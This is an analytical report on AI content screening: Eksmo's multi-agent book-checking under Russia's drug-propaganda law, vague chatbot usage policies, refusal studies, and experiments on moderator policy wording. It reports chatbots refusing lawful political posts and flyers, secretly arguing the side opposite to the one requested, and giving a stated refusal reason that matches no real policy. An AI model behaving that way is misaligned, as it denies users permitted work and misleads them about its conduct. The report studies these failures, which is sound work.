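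Grigoryev said the program would flag only instructions on "how to make, find, or distribute" drugs. This was a sensible limit, since software can probably recognise instructions more reliably than an attractive portrayal of drugs. But it left out the vaguest parts of the definition, so a novel that made drugs attractive could pass the check and still break the law. Grigoryev is not reported to have promised that Roskomnadzor would take no action against books its program had passed. Such a promise would have removed much of the risk, even if the wording stayed vague. He did say that the Interior Ministry had agreed not to treat libraries as offenders for distributing books with such content.

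Eksmo's system covers much more. Its general director, Yevgeny Kapyev, described it to the state news agency in August 2026, in RIA Novosti's *В "Эксмо" назвали критерии проверки книг с помощью ИИ* (2026). It works in five steps:

1. The software divides the text, which may be in a foreign language, into fragments small enough to process.
2. The fragments go to three AI agents, which look for sex, drugs and extremism respectively. Other agents look for "foreign agents" and banned organisations, paedophilia, the refusal to have children, LGBT themes, "discrediting" the army, and obscene language.
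3. A second-level agent discards obvious false alarms.
4. More advanced and expensive models, trained on current laws and court practice, classify the possible violation in whatever remains.
5. A human editor receives everything that carries even the slightest risk and makes the decision.

Russian court practice is a poor source for training a model to interpret vague words, because it consists of cases that the authorities chose to bring. A model trained on those cases would have seen many reasons for finding a violation and few examples of lawful books. It would have had hardly any cases on the new drug definition, because the definition was less than a year old.

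### Confirmed and suspected mistakes

Only one of the reported mistakes definitely came from the software. According to Meduza's *Biographies of Bulgakov and Vysotsky to be labeled*, Kapyev said a neural network had flagged the surname of the writer Denis Dragunsky as drug propaganda because of the word "drug". This is presumably because the surname begins with the letters Russians use to spell the English word.

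Meduza seems to attribute this error to the state's program, though Eksmo also had software. If the state's program was responsible, it did more than Grigoryev had described, since a surname contains no information about how to make, find or distribute anything. Either way, a better definition of propaganda would not have helped, because no reading of the law, however strict, covers Dragunsky's name.

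The labels on children's books were also mistakes, but AI's role in them is unproven. LitRes, the online retailer Ozon, the publisher AST and several other companies attached warnings about illegal drug use to books including *The Hobbit*, *The Three Little Pigs*, *Peter Pan* and *Treasure Island*. Meduza's *Russian e-book platforms add drug-use warnings to classic books* quotes LitRes as saying that the labels were errors and that "in most cases" they came from data supplied by the rights holders. A rights holder's AI may have produced that data, or an employee may have ticked one box for a whole catalogue. Shops could then copy the wrong entry without checking the book.

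In April 2026 the independent outlet Verstka found drug warnings on a collection of Pushkin's poems, Gogol's "The Nose" and "Viy", Turgenev's *Fathers and Sons* and a collection of Tolstoy's stories for children. Krasheninnikov had promised that the law would not cover literary classics, and none of these titles was on the Russian Book Union's list of books to label. Verstka suggested that isolated mentions of drugs or faulty automated classification might explain the warnings, but Meduza's *Russian e-book platforms attach drug-harm labels to works by Pushkin, Gogol* calls the reason "unclear".

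Some of the books do mention drugs. The Moscow Times' *Russian Platforms Label Pushkin, Gogol Classics Under ‘Drug Propaganda’ Law* notes that a wounded character in Bulgakov's *The White Guard* receives morphine as medical treatment. The law's definition includes information about the medical use of drugs that harm health, so a person reading it literally could label the novel without using software, even though it looks as if software or staff ignored the context.

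The cut-off date also caused confusion, because the trade did not know whether 1 August 1990 applied to the work or to the edition in the shop. Publishers had labelled novels by Erich Maria Remarque and John Steinbeck because the Russian translations appeared after 1990. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Минцифры изменило правила маркировки книг по закону против пропаганды наркотиков* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Grigoryev announced that a work first made public before the date, in any form, needed no label when reissued, and that this included translations. Until then, a person who read the date cautiously could have labelled a modern edition of Gogol.

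### A list that kept growing

The Book Union's list shows how far labelling spread when people made the decisions. The union published it in March 2026 so that publishers, shops and libraries would apply the law consistently. It had first tried and failed to get every book already in print exempted. Publishers enter their own books after checking them against the ministry's criteria, according to Business Magazine's *Russia publishes list of books requiring marking due to drug references* (2026). Shops and libraries can ask the rights holder to check a book they have doubts about.

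By June the list had about 2,500 works, reportedly including a selection of Lenin's writings. The union's president, former prime minister Sergei Stepashin, ordered the list removed from the website. According to Mamrov in *KP.RU*, Stepashin said that the people who wrote the law should publish such lists themselves and that the situation must not become absurd. Earlier that month, presidential aide Vladimir Medinsky had also pointed to the lack of clear criteria for labelling.

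The list was back by 3 August, with 3,496 books. Popov (2026), in *В России начнут маркировать книги о Цое, Хое и "Агате Кристи"*, names Anthony Burgess's *A Clockwork Orange* among the recent additions. The novel came out in 1962, so it seems to be exempt under the ministry's June clarification. Publishers gain very little by removing an unneeded label and risk a fine if they have misunderstood the exemption.

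A label is a much milder result than a withdrawal. Readers can still buy *A Clockwork Orange*, with an exclamation mark and a warning attached. The drug law lets publishers keep a doubtful book on sale by labelling it, but Article 6.21 does not.

### What automation changed

The most obvious change is that a company can afford to check far more books. If a person needs eight hours to read a book, reading LitRes's catalogue would take about 7 million hours, or a year's work for nearly 4,000 people. No bookseller would pay for that. Before the software existed, booksellers worried about the ban had to go by reputation, as the independent bookshop did when it removed everything published by Kolonna.

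Cheap AI checks could have saved some of Kolonna's books, because the shop could have kept the harmless ones. But they also bring suspicion on books that nobody had complained about, such as Gogol's, which a human censor with a limited budget would be unlikely to have checked for narcotics.

Dividing books into fragments also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a harmless novel has 300 fragments, nine agents read each of them, and each agent wrongly flags one fragment in a thousand. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^2700, or about 93 per cent. A second-level agent that discarded nine false alarms in ten would cut this to about 24 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why Eksmo needs its second step and why even a very accurate system could send a large share of harmless novels to an editor.

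The law's exception for art also requires knowledge of the whole book, because a fragment can't show whether a drug scene is integral to the artistic concept. A narrator who praises cocaine in chapter two may die of it in chapter twenty. Kapyev did not explain whether the more advanced models receive the whole book or only the passages that the earlier agents flagged. If they receive only the passages, they can't apply the exception properly, however much case law they have learned. Human experts have made the same mistake, as when the Interior Ministry's specialist found propaganda scattered through Eksmo's picture book about a pigeon.

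Finally, someone has to decide how much risk is too much. Suppose a passage has probability p of bringing a penalty of L, and having an editor look at it costs r. A publisher who cares only about money should send the passage to the editor whenever pL is greater than r. If L is 600,000 roubles and r is 600 roubles, that means any passage with a risk above one in a thousand. Kapyev's phrase "the slightest risk" is therefore quite a reasonable rule for deciding what an editor should see.

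It becomes harmful if the editor uses a similar rule to decide what readers should see. Suppose a doubtful paragraph adds 6,000 roubles to a novel's earnings. With the same penalty, cutting it saves money on average once the risk exceeds 1 per cent, so the editor would remove many paragraphs that were 98 per cent certain to be lawful. Since Eksmo's own staff were prosecuted, the company has reason to fear something much worse than a fine. That raises L, which lowers both thresholds, although the wording of the law and the software may not have changed.

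### The publishers' defence

Kapyev defends the system by saying that "the machine does not make the final decision". He says the software clears obviously safe text and leaves the rest to a person. If so, it can't suppress a book by itself, and its only unreviewed mistakes are passages it wrongly clears, which favour the author. Somebody evidently noticed the Dragunsky error, since Kapyev told the story as an example of a foolish mistake. The realistic alternative may also be worse, because a company that can't check its books may withdraw them in bulk, and a person reading at speed would make mistakes too.

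The defence is less convincing about what happens after the software flags a passage. Editors who cut the passage can point to the software if anyone complains, but they take personal responsibility if they overrule a system trained on court decisions. Eksmo's group has also dismissed employees who were unwilling to apply its requirements, which gives the remaining editors another reason to be careful. Kapyev did not tell RIA Novosti how often editors restore flagged passages, so it is hard to judge how much independence they have.

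The defence also does not cover the mislabelled children's books. Whatever produced those labels, customers saw *The Three Little Pigs* wrongly labelled as containing drugs before anyone with the power to stop it noticed the mistake.

These cases can't show how much of the damage came from vague wording, because the law, the penalties and the software all changed within about a year. Controlled tests of AI moderators can separate the effect of wording from other factors. In the book trade, authors are probably best placed to resist needless cuts, because they care more about a paragraph than a frightened editor does. Eksmo says some of them have refused to change their texts.

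## Are AI companies' content policies vague, and do their chatbots refuse lawful requests?

Chatbot companies leave some of the most important words in their usage policies undefined, especially "hate". Their chatbots also refuse lawful requests, although models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic refused a much smaller share in 2025 than in 2024. The policies were still vague when refusals fell, so vague wording can't explain the drop.

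### The policies in force in late 2026

OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists no change to the company's rules on hate or misinformation. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to company terms, dates the current version of Anthropic's policy to 12 November 2026. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* covers the AI tools in Google products.

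| Developer | Hate | False information | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "hate-based violence": no definition | "deceit" and "impersonation": no definition, and no mention of misinformation | "age-inappropriate content" for minors: examples |
| Anthropic | "hateful behavior": no definition, but a related ban on discrimination names eight attributes | "deceptive or misleading information": a list of subjects, but no test of what misleads | "harmful idealization of body weight": examples |
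| Google | "Hatred or hate speech": no definition | "misleading activities": examples, such as scams | "harmful activities": examples |

None of these phrases is as broad as "raises interest in". A history of the Ku Klux Klan may well raise readers' interest in racial hatred, but few people would say that the book promotes or facilitates hatred. OpenAI's phrase is the narrowest of the three because it requires violence as well as hate.

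The nearest equivalent to "distorted ideas" is "misleading information". Applying either phrase requires knowing what is accurate. That is possible for the date of an election or the dose of a drug. But for the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory, whoever applies the rule has to take a side or allow both. The Russian phrase is even harder to apply, because no evidence could settle whether two kinds of relationship are socially equivalent.

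Defining a term can also make a rule worse. In early 2024, Cohere was the only one of six companies to define misinformation, and its definition included "harmful false claims about government policies, or public figures". Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, objected that a company could use this definition to enforce an official version of events.

Some of the wording has become narrower. Anthropic's June 2024 policy forbade users to "depict support for" people or organisations associated with extremism, which might have covered a novel with a sympathetic terrorist. The current version forbids "material support" instead. Anthropic has also dropped "any other identifying trait" from its list of protected attributes. OpenAI's rules banned misinformation without defining it when Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) collected them in mid-2025.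 That has since changed, so part of their criticism no longer applies.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had no rule on hate speech at all in 2025. It now operates as SpaceXSI, and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) asks for use that is lawful, "responsible and safe for humanity". That is a statement of purpose more than a rule, and nobody could use it to decide a doubtful case.

### A test from human rights law

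The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, published the 2024 and 2025 studies. Its researchers judged the policies by Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds states, not companies. Under Article 19, a restriction on speech must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids, serve an accepted aim such as public order or the rights of others, and restrict no more speech than that aim requires.

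The researchers judged the policies' clarity with six checks based on questions from the UN's special rapporteurs on freedom of expression. They checked whether each policy on hate specified whom it protects, why the company restricts the speech, what kinds of speech it covers, and whether anyone, such as a journalist, is exempt. For false information, they checked whether the policy defined the term and stated the harm the company wants to prevent.

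In 2024 all six companies failed every check. In 2025 the French company Mistral AI did best, passing three. It had a closed list of protected groups, though its separate terms of service ended a similar list with "etc." Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues admit that they marked generously, which may account for some of the improvement. No company passed the checks on giving reasons for its rules or on exemptions. Google did allow exceptions for educational or artistic purposes and for "substantial benefits to the public", but the researchers judged this wording too loose to pass.

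The checks measure more than vagueness. A ban on printing a particular slur would be perfectly clear even if the company gave no reason for it and exempted nobody. The researchers scored only the terms of service and usage policies, not behaviour specifications such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and they didn't test whether different readers would apply a policy in the same way. They did establish that a user who reads only the usage policy can't tell where the limits are, which is still true for "hateful behavior" and "hate speech".

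### Refusals in 2024 and 2025

The 2024 study used 28 prompts on subjects such as abortion, colonialism and transgender athletes, usually with one prompt for each side of a dispute. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama chose opinions that might offend people but international human rights law does not treat as incitement. Many of the opinions were popular. In a 2023 poll they cite, 69 per cent of Americans thought transgender athletes should play only on teams that match their birth gender.

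Ten of the 28 prompts asked for the arguments some people make for a position, and the other 18 asked for a Facebook post defending one. The researchers gave each prompt once to six free chatbots but scored only five, because Cohere's answers were too muddled to use.

The five chatbots refused 58 of the 140 requests, or 41 per cent, and all but three of the refusals were of requests to write Facebook posts. Anthropic's Claude gave arguments every time it was asked for them but refused to write any of the posts. AI21 Labs' chatbot refused only two requests. The researchers scored leniently, counting it as an answer when Inflection's chatbot, Pi, wrote 55 words on the case against transgender women in women's tournaments and 92 rebutting it.

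They repeated the exercise in early 2025 and reported that some models had become more open. One author later told Big Think that most had. The third round, in August and September 2025, was the largest, with 64 prompts for each of eight models. New subjects included Taiwan's status, the war in Ukraine, and the ban on Marine Le Pen standing for president of France. The table shows the share of prompts each model answered and the number of clarity checks its developer passed.

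| Developer and model | Checks passed, of six | Arguments (24) | Facebook posts (40) | All prompts | Same developer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | No rules to check | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral AI, Medium 3.1 | 3 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 0 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
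| DeepSeek, V3.1 | 1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 0 | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

Only the two Chinese models refused to set out arguments, and all of those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the treatment of Uyghurs. Chinese law is the likely reason. The American models refused only requests for Facebook posts.

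That pattern has at least two possible explanations. A policy against "promoting" hatred distinguishes between reporting an opinion and arguing for it, and the models may have learned an over-cautious version of that distinction. Alternatively, the developers may not want to supply text that a user can publish immediately. OpenAI now forbids using its services for "political campaigning", which could cover some of these posts even though that rule is not about hate.

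### Did the models change, or the prompts?

The average refusal rate fell from 41 per cent in 2024 to 17 per cent in late 2025, but the two averages cover different companies. AI21 Labs and Inflection had dropped out by the second round, and five developers had joined. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the only companies in both rounds, together refused 49 per cent of the prompts in 2024 and 19 per cent in 2025.

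The mix of prompts hardly changed. Requests for Facebook posts made up 64 per cent of the first set and 63 per cent of the second. The subjects did change, and the new ones may have been easier for American models. If the researchers kept all 18 original requests for posts when they expanded the set, it is possible to calculate how much this could matter.

Google's chatbot refused 12 of those 18 in 2024, and its successor refused six of 40 posts in 2025, so at least six of the original refusals became answers. OpenAI's model refused eight posts in 2024 and 13 in 2025, and those 13 could include all of the original eight. Claude refused 18 and then 17, which proves only that at least one of its original refusals became an answer. The real change was probably larger for both Google's chatbot and Claude, but only Google's figures rule out easier prompts as the main cause of the drop in refusals.

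The researchers also switched from typing prompts into free chatbots in 2024 to using a script in 2025 to query the default models for paying customers. They repeated 12 prompts per model by hand in the chat interface and found no significant difference. They gave each model each prompt only once, in English, so a gap of two or three answers between models means very little.

The Future of Free Speech advocates more open expression, and its researchers chose the prompts by agreement among themselves. This probably affects their choice of subjects and their view of which refusals are excessive. It matters less for the refusal counts, since people seldom disagree about whether a chatbot has refused. The researchers invited all eight companies to comment on the questionnaire and the findings, and published the replies in an appendix. Meta's own testing is consistent with their findings. The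 company reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7 per cent with Llama 3.3 to below 2 per cent with Llama 4.

A more serious weakness is that the study contains no harmful requests. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes a more balanced test, with 300 harmful election prompts and 300 legitimate ones. The legitimate prompts include requests for campaign material, which OpenAI's policy forbids. Refusing the same request could therefore count as over-refusal for Claude but as correct for ChatGPT.

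### Posts that argued the opposite case

Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University avoided choosing the subjects by hand. In a companion chapter to the 2025 report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, they describe an automatic method:

1. They sampled 50 headlines from 30 news outlets that attract many American readers.
2. AI models turned the headlines into 264 questions of opinion, such as whether the state should go on funding public broadcasting.
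3. GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each wrote four texts per question: an answer of yes, an answer of no, and a social media post for each side.
4. GPT-4o judged which side each text had taken. Its judgements were 89 per cent accurate when the researchers checked them against human coders.

None of the four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok) refused any request outright. When they answered the questions directly, all four took the requested side more than 90 per cent of the time. They were less reliable when writing posts. When asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek argued "yes" 22 per cent of the time. When asked for "yes", GPT-4o argued "no" 11 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 13 per cent. Gemini and Grok switched sides in 2 to 6 per cent of posts.

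Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues would have counted a post as a refusal if it argued the opposite of what the user requested. Greene and Shapiro worry that users may be unaware of the switch. Someone who asks for a post attacking public broadcasting and receives one praising it will presumably notice, but a program that publishes posts automatically would not detect the change.

Some of the switches look like mistakes. GPT-4o changed sides on whether drug arrests in Bali would affect tourism, and no usage policy forbids an opinion about that. The models had to deal with several questions at once and find arguments before writing, so they may sometimes have argued the wrong side by mistake. Other switches are easier to connect with content rules or national politics. For example, DeepSeek defended China when asked to argue that the country was destabilising the Middle East.

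On LGBT subjects, all four models sometimes argued the opposite side from the one requested. When asked to argue "yes", Gemini and Grok each did this in 13 per cent of posts, DeepSeek in 27 per cent and GPT-4o in 33 per cent. The examples include requests for posts suggesting that people should be ashamed of being bisexual. In those cases the models withheld hostile speech about gay and bisexual people, whereas Russian publishers have mostly cut sympathetic speech.

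The study also found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the headlines behind 21 of the questions as "harassment", and 16 of those questions concerned LGBT subjects. Greene and Shapiro don't say whether the headlines were abusive or the tool flags the subject too readily. The models wrote all the texts despite the flags.

### Protest flyers and foreign leaders

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten models in March 2026. Its paper, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, describes requests for a protest flyer and a satirical poem about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or don't enforce them. The researchers sent every request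 five times, in English, from an Australian internet address.

On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the first group and 14 per cent of those about the second, but the rates behind these averages varied very widely.

| Model | Refused, places without enforced laws | Refused, places with enforced laws |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
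| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. It refused all five against the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia and Xi Jinping. When it declined to criticise Turkey's president, it sometimes cited a rule against attacking any political figure, "regardless of country". Its flyers against Trump show that it followed no such rule. A model's stated reason for refusing is poor evidence of the actual reason, and it could mislead a user into believing the company has a policy that doesn't exist.

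Many of these refusals seem to go beyond the companies' own rules. Anthropic's current policy tells users to obey the law in their own jurisdiction, and Thailand's law on insulting the king doesn't apply to someone in Australia. Foreign law also can't fully explain the refusals. Taiwan protects political speech well, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, mainly because of the Claude models. The models may be reacting to controversy about a place as much as to its laws.

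The Oversight Board could not establish the cause, which might be the training data, later training or deliberate restrictions. In *An Export We Don't Want*, board member Suzor writes that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

The board also asked for material that most developers would want their models to treat with care, such as theoretical justifications for violence against a government. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, which never refused to criticise anybody, refused 72 and 73 per cent of these requests, while every other model refused more than 90 per cent. Whether it is a fault that these two complied more often depends on the text, since a philosophy student might have a good reason to ask when killing a tyrant is justified.

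### One policy, several refusal rates

*AI chatbots refuse to produce 'controversial' output* (2024), the Hawaii Tribune-Herald version of the first study, explains that the prompts were tested "to show how vague and broad use policies can affect users". The full report notes more cautiously that rules on subjects other than hate may have blocked some requests, while the newspaper version makes the stronger and more interesting claim that vague policies lead to refusals.

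The 2025 results give that claim only slight support. Mistral passed the most clarity checks and answered 95 per cent of the prompts, while Alibaba passed none and answered 53 per cent. The companies in between do not follow this pattern. Google, Meta and DeepSeek passed one check each and refused 9, 5 and 20 per cent respectively. Anthropic passed two but refused 27 per cent. xAI had no rule on hate and its model refused nothing, but a company that wants a permissive chatbot would probably choose both.

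Google's record over time is better evidence, because it involves a single company. In January 2024, when its chatbot refused 54 per cent of the prompts, Google banned "content that promotes or encourages hatred". By mid-2025 the phrase was "hatred or hate speech", which is no clearer, but the refusal rate that summer was 9 per cent. Google announced in *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the new text changed neither its rules nor "how we enforce them". The new text did add exceptions for educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses, but a Facebook post about abortion would not normally qualify for any of them. Most of the fall must have come from something other than the published wording, such as how Google trained or filtered its newer model.

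The Oversight Board tested two models from the same company, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, in the same month with the same requests. On the countries with enforced laws, one model refused none of the requests and the other refused 30 per cent. The board had switched off the optional filters of the cloud services it used, so those filters can't account for the difference.

Published wording alone therefore doesn't determine how often a chatbot refuses, though the companies' unpublished rules may have become clearer or more permissive while the public text stayed vague.

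Vague wording may still matter because it lets a company change how much its chatbot refuses without changing its rules. A rule against "hatred or hate speech" is loose enough for a company to defend refusing either half of these lawful prompts or a tenth of them. Google went from refusing about half to about a tenth and described its rules as unchanged. It could go back just as easily, and a user whose post about abortion was suddenly unacceptable would find nothing in the policy to prove that Google had violated it.

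## Does more detailed wording make AI moderators flag less lawful material?

Researchers can test the effect of wording much more directly on AI moderators than on chatbots, because they can change a moderator's policy while keeping the model and the posts the same. In the experiment that comes closest to a direct test, detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. Other experiments suggest that the effect depends heavily on the added wording and the model.

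### Bluesky's policy at four levels of detail

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave twelve general-purpose models the rules of Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. The models judged the same posts, including any images, under four versions of the rules.

| Version | Words | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
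| Labels | 242 | A one-sentence definition of each label, such as "threat" or "porn" |
| Labels and rationale | 1,816 | The definitions, plus Bluesky's community guidelines |
| Labels and details | 1,440 | The definitions, plus the scope of each label and its exceptions |
| All three | 3,014 | Everything above |

Even the shortest version has definitions, though some are little help. The label "rude", for instance, covers "rude or impolite content".

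Bluesky doesn't publish the detailed rules its human moderators use, so the researchers assembled their own. For nudity, gore and self-harm, they had an AI model write policy points from the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier behind Bluesky's automatic labels. For rudeness, threats and intolerance, they took phrases from Bluesky's transparency report.

They tested the models on four sets of 1,000 posts, which they had first judged themselves.

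| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Share that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Drawn from everything published between March and December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Labelled by Bluesky, spread evenly over nine kinds of harm | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Very similar to labelled posts, but left alone by Bluesky | 34.6% |
| Safe | Published by verified organisations such as news outlets and governments | 0% |

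Two authors judged every post separately, and a third settled the disagreements that remained. None was a professional moderator. They agreed well overall, but they initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the 27 they finally decided had broken a rule. Most disputes concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats.

Posts that break these rules are rarely illegal. Bluesky allows consensual adult material that carries a label, and rudeness is legal in most places. A false positive in this experiment is a post that the rules would leave unlabelled, and nearly all such posts are presumably lawful.

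### Fewer flags and better scores

On the random posts, models flagged the most when they had only the labels, and far more than the human judges did. Adding the rationale reduced flagging for most models, and adding the details reduced it for all of them. The full policy was twice as long as the labels and details alone but sometimes led to slightly more flagging, so the policy's content mattered more than its length.

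A moderator can reduce its flagging rate simply by missing more violations, so the researchers also needed a measure of accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged posts that truly break a rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the moderator flags. Bluesky's own system had a precision of 1.00 on the random posts, because it flagged nothing harmless, but a recall of only 0.12, because it missed nearly nine violations in ten. F1 combines the two measures:

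F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall, and the lower of the two affects it more. Bluesky's system has an F1 of 0.22, whereas the ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 0.56.

Detailed rules raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. In a hypothetical example, a moderator catches 18 of 27 rule-breaking posts and wrongly flags 30 others, for an F1 of 0.48. If more detailed rules halve the wrongful flags to 15 and the moderator still catches the same 18 posts, its F1 rises to 0.60, a 25 per cent improvement. Fewer false positives could therefore account for the whole gain.

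The final figures are close to the real results for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of the models. With the full policy, it had a recall of 0.67, so it caught about 18 of the 27 violations. Its precision was 0.55, so it flagged about 33 posts in all, 15 of them wrongly. The same calculation works for the other moderators.

| Moderator, on 1,000 random posts | Precision | Recall | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
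|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 17 | 21 | 10 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 18 | 25 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 16 | 35 | 11 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 3 | 0 | 24 |

These counts are approximate. No whole number of posts out of 27 gives a recall of 0.58, so the scoring probably left out a few posts. With so few violations, one post changes recall by about four percentage points.

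Rule-breaking posts are so rare that even an accurate moderator is wrong about many of the posts it flags. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged fewer than 4 per cent of the harmless posts, yet about two-thirds of its flags were mistakes. The researchers collected 1.14 billion posts over those ten months, so Gemini's rate of 15 wrongful flags per thousand would mean about 17 million wrongful flags. A platform could have people check every flag, as Eksmo's editors check passages its software picks out, but they would spend much of their time on harmless material.

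The same four models flagged none of the posts from verified organisations, which suggests that the harmless posts at risk of being flagged are ordinary users' swearing, jokes and arguments.

### Did the rules become clearer, or narrower?

The added details included exceptions. The definition of "rude" includes "crude language", so a moderator given only that definition has reason to flag someone who swears at a late train. The detailed version allows crude language that isn't an attack on a person or group. It also excludes dark humour and exaggeration from the label for threats. A model that received these exceptions would flag less even if it had understood the original rule perfectly.

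But not all the details narrowed the rules. The details for the label "sexual" list women in sports bras and men whose underwear shows above their trousers, which a reader might not expect from the short definition. Flagging still fell overall, perhaps because rude remarks are more common than such clothing. The results don't separate the effect of each detail, so they don't show how much of the fall came from clearer wording.

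The human judges worked from the same short definitions as the models, but they also wrote a codebook for difficult cases, which treated humour and untargeted strong language as safe. Models given only the labels had to guess these conventions. Spelling them out brought the models closer to the judges, which is roughly what a clear rule is supposed to do, but here it also made the rule narrower.

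Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 gave the same verdict at all four levels on 95 and 96 per cent of the random posts. Most of these posts are so plainly harmless that hardly any version of the policy would lead a model to flag them, which makes the effect of wording look small. The verdicts changed on the other 4 or 5 per cent, or 40 or 50 posts, which is more than the total number of posts that broke a rule.

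The 3,014-word version did not settle every case either. When Gemma 4 labelled a post "rude" and Qwen 3.5 did not, Gemma tended to cite the definition and Qwen the exceptions. Applying an exception for "substantive criticism" still requires someone to judge what is substantive. Two of the authors reviewed such disagreements and agreed on the better decision only 40 per cent of the time.

Past decisions can partly replace detailed rules. Majumdar and colleagues gave the models the short definitions, along with ten labelled posts for each label and ten safe posts. When they chose the most typical posts for each label, Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with the full policy. When they chose the past posts most similar to the one under review, models flagged too much, especially for rudeness. Most of the examples were posts that Bluesky had labelled, so the models were given many precedents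 for flagging a borderline post and few for leaving it alone. Eksmo's system may have the same problem, since its models learn from Russian court practice.

### Experiments that change only the definition

A cleaner test would change one element of a definition at a time. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) did this in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*. They collected 20 definitions of hate speech from research papers, platform policies, official documents and two chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements, such as the target, the list of protected attributes and the exceptions. They then recombined most of these elements in fixed wording and gave the resulting definitions to three small models. The correct answers stayed the same whichever definition the model had.

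Adding a definition had opposite effects on how often two of the models flagged harmless posts. Llama 3, which already tended to flag them, flagged more, though it also missed less hate speech. Mistral tended to miss hate speech, and it flagged fewer harmless posts when given a definition. A company that tested its new wording on only one of these models would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

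Exceptions had a more predictable effect. With no definition, Mistral misjudged 35 per cent of the test posts that look hateful but aren't. With a definition that excluded attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions, it misjudged 23 per cent. But its error rate on hate speech with disguised spelling rose from 21 to 29 per cent. The exception seems to have made the model more lenient even towards posts that the exception didn't cover.

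The models struggled most with posts that quote hatred in order to condemn it, such as a test sentence that calls anyone who says "I hate gay people" a bigot. Llama 3, the best performer of the three, misjudged 94 per cent of sentences like this. Vague wording is unlikely to be the cause, because no sensible definition of hate speech covers these sentences. The model was probably reacting to the quoted words.

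### Friendly and hostile uses of the same slur

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied a more difficult distinction, whether a slur is being reclaimed. Linguists call a slur reclaimed when members of the group it targets use it with pride or affection. The study used 300 posts containing one of three slurs, aimed at Black people, gay people and women. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post, and for about 59 per cent of the posts, a majority considered the use reclaimed.

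ShieldGemma, a Google safety model, takes a written policy and estimates the probability that a post violates it. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hostile ones. They conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. That may be slightly harsh, since the fall was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, but the statement clearly made the model more lenient toward some abuse too.

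ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. F1 here measures how well a system finds reclaimed uses, so it favors lenient systems. A program that called every post reclaimed would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.59, for an F1 of about 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's.

The general-purpose models received definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use instead. As a result, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 agreed with the community more often, while Llama 3 and WildChat did worse. The definitions affected the models' explanations more consistently, as the models used the new vocabulary whatever their verdict. "Reclamatory", a word from the prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a use was hostile. A model's repetition of the policy's terms is therefore weak evidence that it applied the policy.

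All of these models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may separate the two uses better. But any moderator, human or AI, who sees only the text would still have some difficulty, because whether a slur is affectionate can depend on who wrote it and to whom. A more detailed definition can't supply that information.

### More text, different format

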